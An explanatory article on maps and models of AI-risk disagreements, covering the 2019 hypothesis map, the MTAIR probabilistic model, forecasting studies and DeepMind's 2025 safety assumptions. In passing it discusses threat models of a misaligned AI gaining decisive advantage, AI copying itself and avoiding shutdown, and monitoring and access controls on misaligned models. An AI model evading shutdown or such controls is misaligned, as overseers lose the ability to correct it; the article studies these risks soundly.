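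The most direct use on record is by a commenter who wrote in October 2021 that they had started using the map to analyse technology companies, but who reported no findings about any company. They tried to number and rename the boxes to make them easier to cite, found faults in the layout and the arrows, and began to rebuild the whole diagram in belief-network software, where each claim can have a probability. They stopped, feeling uneasy about reworking somebody else's project without talking to them, and asked whether the map was still relevant to anyone and whether a newer version existed.

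There is no record among these uses of two people settling or narrowing a dispute with the map. The exchange about careful developers came closest, but there the commenter and Cottier agreed on what the map lacked. The forecasting questions did lead some people to revise their views, because their numerical answers exposed problems. Kokotajlo reconsidered two numbers after a reader pointed out how far apart they were, and conceded that one might be too optimistic. Another participant lowered an estimate after realising that they had misread the question.

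### What did readers find missing or puzzling?

The commenter who raised the question of careful developers also pointed out that the map covers only accidents, leaving out misuse and structural risks, such as AI making nuclear war more likely. The commenter thought this was reasonable for a post about alignment but wanted the post to say so more plainly. Cottier replied that the choice was partly due to personal interest, and that too little had been written about those other risks to support a similar map, but admitted to not having read much of that literature. The commenter agreed that the literature was smaller, and suggested that one cause was that people often write about "AI x-risk" when they mean only accidents, so readers forget the other risks or assume they are small.

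The map also omits timelines, meaning beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Shah gave a very uncertain 50% chance of AGI within two decades, but the map has no place for this estimate. A commenter observed that somebody who expects AGI soon may choose to work on current machine learning because proofs and foundational theory would take too long. Two people could therefore give the same answer in every box and still disagree about what to work on. Cottier replied that he and Shah had not tried to account fully for timelines and that other people were preparing more detailed work on them.

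Some of the arrows puzzled readers. One reader asked why an arrow ran from *Agentive AGI?* to a box about humans being economically outcompeted. Only a few months after publication, Cottier could not be certain of the original reason and offered a new one. AI systems that compete with humans are in some sense optimising against them, Cottier suggested, and goal-directedness makes this worse. It is hard for other people to dispute an arrow when even its author has to reconstruct the reason for it.

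The commenter who was analysing companies found two arrows missing. One would run from *ML scales to AGI?* to a box called "Many Powerful AIs". The other would run from the box for comprehensive AI services to feedback loops, since better tools should make it easier to correct course. The second omission matters for the procedure because a person who expects services instead of an agent cannot follow arrows from that box to the research approach that suits them. The written commentary makes the connection, but a reader who uses only the diagram could miss it.

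The same commenter guessed that Cottier and Shah's tools had made the diagram hard to revise or check for errors. They drew it in Google Drawings, and in the post they regret the lack of software that could neatly embed the commentary. When a reader suggested moving some boxes to make them stand out, Cottier was willing to change the boxes' design but not their position, because moving them would clutter the arrows further. The resulting map is a fixed picture, so readers can't enter an answer and see what follows from it.

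In a more fundamental criticism, posted as a comment under *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, Gyrodiot wanted to know which premises a line of research rests on and which events or results would make it irrelevant. The map does not readily show either. Its arrows do not identify the premises that a particular project needs. A reader could work these out by combining the diagram with the commentary and the recommended reading, but Gyrodiot found this inconvenient.

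Christiano's tree, from a 2019 talk, has a different purpose. It starts from the goal of making AI go well and divides it into smaller problems, one of which is alignment. Further down, it divides alignment by the kind of algorithm developers want to align. For learning algorithms, it separates choosing the right training objective from making sure the trained system robustly pursues it. Nearby problems share concepts and techniques. The tree shows where a project belongs, but not who doubts its premises, and people who disagree about whether machine learning will scale could accept the same tree.

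Gyrodiot wanted to start from one item in the tree, such as iterated amplification, and move upwards by repeatedly asking why it matters. Developers would use amplification to build a better teacher for an AI system, which they need because they want the system to surpass any human teacher. The system needs a teacher because it learns from feedback. When AI Impacts asked Christiano what would happen if AGI came from something other than learning, he said his solution might be "totally useless", or might share some subproblems with the one that people actually needed. The map's *ML scales to AGI?* box covers the premise that AGI will come from learning. The map has no box for another premise that amplification depends on, which is that people can break hard problems into parts small enough for weaker systems to solve.

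## How do later crux maps differ from it?

Cottier later helped extend the 2019 map through the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which set out to add hypotheses, debates and newer research, and then to turn the result into a probabilistic model. Others have since collected forecasts, paired sceptics with worried experts, or written down the premises behind a research plan.

### MTAIR's model

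David Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander led MTAIR, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded its first year. The eight-post series *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) began on the Alignment Forum on 28 July 2021. Cottier wrote the posts on mesa-optimisation and safety research, and co-wrote the one on how advanced AI might fail. Shah gave feedback.

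Most of the model's modules open into their own smaller diagrams, so the team did not have to fit everything onto one sheet. Five input modules cover neuroscience, AI progress, hardware progress, the race to build advanced AI, and analogies with cases such as human evolution. They feed into modules on how developers might reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, the project's counterpart to AGI), how suddenly capabilities would grow, and whether mesa-optimisers would appear. Other modules cover safety research.

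The model ends in two kinds of catastrophe. In one, a misaligned HLMI or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, people gradually lose control, as in *Creeping failure?*. Misalignment can be prevented by aligning the system in advance or by correcting its course later. The finished model would also estimate when HLMI will arrive, a question the 2019 map leaves out.

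An arrow from A to B in MTAIR means that the probability of B depends at least partly on the probability of A, whether or not A causes B. For example, whether HLMI is agentive affects whether it would plausibly try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it would try and whether it could succeed both affect the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of catastrophe.

The arrows form a *directed acyclic graph*, which means that no path along them leads from a box back to itself. A computer can therefore work from the inputs through to the outcomes. But the graph can't contain a loop like the one around *ML scales to AGI?* in the 2019 map. A modeller would have to cut the loop or spread it over several time steps, which requires more boxes and more numbers.

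The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models. They planned to collect estimates from experts, which users could replace with their own, and to run a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer would draw a random value for each uncertain quantity based on the estimates, record whether that run ended in catastrophe, and repeat this many times. The share of runs ending in catastrophe would be the estimated risk. A user could change one estimate, such as the speed of hardware progress, and see whether a safety strategy still looked worthwhile.

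Most of the quantitative work was still a plan in 2021. According to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post in the series, the team had tried pile sorting only among themselves. In pile sorting, an expert sorts cards with AI safety terms into groups and explains the grouping. The team wanted to learn what experts meant by the terms before asking for probabilities, because two researchers who understand "mesa-optimiser" differently would be answering different questions. They had not yet found a clear way to summarise the results, and they acknowledged that the diagram might prove more valuable than the numbers.

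In June 2022 the team published a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*. Its abstract describes an "initial" software implementation that can take probability estimates, but gives no estimate of the risk. There is no sign that the team later completed the model with estimates from outside experts.

### What probabilities add

An invented example shows what such a model could reveal. Let A be the claim that AGI is agentive. The risk of catastrophe is then:

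risk = P(A) × (risk if A) + P(not A) × (risk if not A)

Three imaginary readers give these estimates:

| Reader | P(A) | Risk if A | Risk if not A | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 42% |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 22% |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 17% |

The second reader disagrees with the first about whether AGI will be agentive. The third agrees with the first on that question but disagrees about what follows from the answer.

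On the 2019 map, the first and third readers would both answer yes to *Agentive AGI?* and might never notice that they disagree. The total risk alone is also misleading, because the second and third readers have similar totals but differ on every estimate that goes into them.

Each pair can also use the numbers to decide what to discuss. If all three readers learned that AGI will be agentive, the first two would both put the risk at 50%, while the third would put it at 20%. The gap between the first and third would grow from 25 points to 30. Those two should therefore discuss how dangerous an agent would be rather than whether anyone will build one.

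The same formula connects four of the questions in *AGI Predictions*. They cover the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI, the chance that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and the chance of a catastrophe in each case. Any three answers determine the fourth. One reader's intuition for the last answer was 41%, but the other three implied 47.6%, so the reader decided to enter the calculated figure. Another replied that the order of the questions was arbitrary, and that it would be better to adjust all four answers until they were consistent.

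*AGI Predictions* had no arrows or underlying calculation, so readers had to find such inconsistencies themselves. They could also see other people's answers before entering their own, and one commenter feared this would influence them.

### What probabilities cost

Another reader of *AGI Predictions* rejected the formula itself. This reader thought it quite likely that AI would kill everyone before the economy could grow that fast, in which case neither of the two growth scenarios would happen. The reader could not have expressed this view by putting any set of numbers into the formula.

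The same problem would arise with *Agentive AGI?*, because someone who answers "defer" on the 2019 map because the concept of agency is too vague cannot estimate P(A). *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD business school working paper about AI discussions on a podcast, divides the premises behind such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the invented example, the second reader has a factual dispute with the first, and the third has a causal one. A definitional dispute has to be settled before anyone can make an estimate, and the formula does not cover moral disputes, such as how much the loss of future generations matters.

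A second drawback is false precision. The first reader's 42% looks exact, but it comes from three guesses. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that participants in a workshop with 22 experts doubted that the available data justified very detailed models. When data are sparse, extra detail can make results look more accurate while making them more sensitive to poorly grounded assumptions.

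MTAIR planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasting, which would reduce confidence in the model's results. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that policymakers separately assess the strength of the evidence for and against an outcome. A 50% estimate could come from strong evidence on both sides or from hardly any evidence.

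The third drawback is the labour involved. A yes-or-no hypothesis that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers. The estimates may also be correlated, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of pairs to check grows from 10 for five parameters to 45 for ten. Fifteen parameters, one for each of the 2019 hypotheses, would have 105 pairs. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified.

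*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, by SaferAI, an organisation that models AI risks, describes nine models of cyberattacks carried out with AI. Getting estimates from nine cybersecurity experts for just one of these models took eight weeks and cost $10,000. Cyberattacks at least have a historical record to base estimates on, whereas nobody has ever observed an AGI.

A commenter doubted that all this work improved the answer, and guessed that experts would do better if someone just described the AI model and asked them to estimate the likely damage. The commenter still wanted experts to explain their reasoning so that other people could check it. Krys, a member of the team, replied that in their experience experts did better with narrower questions, but treated whether a model could reliably combine the answers as a separate question. The team has not yet compared its models with data on real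 incidents, so the dispute remains open.

Meyer's 2025 master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tries to remove most of the labour. A language model first turns a written argument into an outline showing which claims causally influence which others. It then adds probabilities to create the kind of network that MTAIR was meant to produce. Meyer applied the method to Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI and reports that it reduced weeks of work to minutes, but calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary.

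Somebody still has to check the output, as a sample of the notation in the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* shows. In the sample, the chance that humans lose control is 20%. The chance of existential catastrophe is 95% if they do and 0.1% if they don't. Those figures imply a total risk of about 19%, but the sample gives 5%.

The chapter also estimates that one MTAIR-style model takes 200 to 400 hours of expert work. It says MTAIR interviewed experts about probabilities, but MTAIR's own posts describe those interviews as planned. The chapter's claim that some disagreements "evaporated" once people had to give numbers therefore needs an example, and it gives none.

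### How much can a crux explain?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the kind of exercise that the 2019 map was meant to help with. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in April and May 2023 of 22 participants chosen because they disagreed strongly. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting, and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

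The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Similarly, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters in an earlier tournament did not materially change either side's views.

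FRI's participants looked for narrower cruxes than Cottier and Shah's. They wanted forecasting questions, usually with answers by 2030, that would change people's estimates of the long-term risk the most on average. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two groups' estimates by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

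The invented example helps explain why answering an important question can close so little of a gap. Learning whether AGI is agentive would remove all disagreement between the first and second readers. It would leave a gap between the first and third of 30 points if the answer was yes and 5 if it was no. Both of these readers think yes is 80% likely, so they should expect an average gap of 25 points, the same as now.

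FRI found more of the disagreement in long-term expectations. Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed humans in almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the median sceptic gave 90% and the median concerned participant 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The 2019 map covers the question about goals fairly well, but it has no box for the difficulty of killing everyone. It also lacks the claim about careful developers, which is part of how society would respond.

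Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a good argument. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. In a hypothesis map, a path of arrows from a claim about agency to a catastrophe is an argument of this kind, so a sceptic could understand every box and still give the path little weight.

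Neither style of reasoning has yet proved more accurate. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI checked 38 questions from the earlier tournament that had answers by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

### Writing down the premises

Gyrodiot wanted a statement of the premises behind a line of research and of what would make that research irrelevant. Two later projects come closer to providing this than the 2019 map does.

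In 2026 a LessWrong writer made a table of research agendas and the open problems on which each had produced evidence. The writer also tried to reduce each problem to a true-or-false proposition and drew a diagram of how the propositions depend on each other. Some of its arrows stand for logical entailment, whereas those in the 2019 map stand only for soft evidence. To meet this stricter standard, the writer had to make some useful distinctions, such as splitting corrigibility into two problems: whether a process for correcting the AI keeps working under pressure, and whether the process that people are monitoring is the one that actually controls the system.

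An AI model helped the writer express the propositions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A reader who inspected the code objected that one result about AI debate covered only an example in which the judge's error makes the verdict wrong. The writer largely agreed and said that the code treats the main propositions as axioms, which still need checking. Lean can confirm what follows from them but not whether they are true. The writer later revised the table and diagram after feedback.

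The other project involves Shah, who had moved to Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, present a plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI, which they define as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They state five assumptions, most of which have a counterpart in the 2019 map:

| Assumption in 2025 | Closest hypothesis in 2019 | Consequence for the plan |
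|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues for the foreseeable future | *ML scales to AGI?* (yes) | Prepare safety methods for today's kind of AI |
| Capabilities do not stop at human level | *ML scales to AGI?* (in part) | Use AI to help supervise AI |
| Timelines are uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | None | Prefer methods that developers can apply quickly |
| Automated research may accelerate progress | *Recursive self improvement?* (by gradual automation) | Let AI take on more of the safety research |
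| Progress is approximately continuous | *Discontinuity to AGI?* and *from AGI?* (no) | Test the plan and correct it as capabilities grow |

On the question in the last row, Cottier and Shah worried about a discontinuity because it would leave little time to correct mistakes. Shah and colleagues use "continuity" to mean only that capabilities will not jump while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They accept that automated research could make those inputs grow very fast, leaving little calendar time. Someone could therefore agree with them about continuity and still doubt that developers will be able to correct mistakes in time.

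They also explain what would happen if the first assumption were false. If the current paradigm stalled, much of their research would matter less, but the danger would also be smaller. If a new paradigm replaced it, many of their plans would no longer suit it, and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

The plan does not depend on an answer to *Agentive AGI?*, because Shah and colleagues intend the same general approach to cover both chatbots and agents. Drexler's picture of many separate components, which in 2019 was a reason to worry less about a single AI agent, is now a possible problem for preventing misuse. If a dangerous capability came from several components working together, and each was easy to reproduce, developers could not block it by adding safeguards to one of them.

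*Broad basin for corrigibility?* is not among the assumptions either, although part of the plan comes close to it. Shah and colleagues expect aligned AI systems to help align their successors before anyone builds superintelligence, much as Christiano's docile animal would help to breed a slightly smarter one. They note that this requires a model that is actually aligned. Monitoring and access controls may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they do not ensure that it does its best to align the next one.

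### Several models instead of one

MTAIR aimed to bring the debates together in a single model. Jackson and colleagues describe an emerging consensus at their workshop that the field should expect to need several models. They are mainly concerned with misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and with some forms of loss of control, but the reasoning applies to alignment too. Similar results from models built on different assumptions increase confidence in those results, while any differences help to identify which assumptions matter most.

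This approach suits disputes about structure, because people who reject each other's diagrams can each build their own. It doesn't settle how to combine the results, and Jackson and colleagues stress that nobody can test such models against catastrophes that have not happened. Comparing two models can show that they disagree, but both could be wrong in the same way.

People may agree on what to do about a risk even if they disagree about its size. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can produce very different estimates of harm and still rank interventions in the same order. The three invented readers are an example. Suppose one research programme would halve the risk from agentive AGI, and another would halve the risk from non-agentive AGI. The first programme would reduce the total risk by 20 percentage points on the first reader's estimates, 7.5 on the second's and 8 on the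 third's. The second programme would reduce it by 1, 3.5 and 0.5 points. All three readers should prefer the first programme if the two cost the same, even though their estimates of the total risk range from 17% to 42%.
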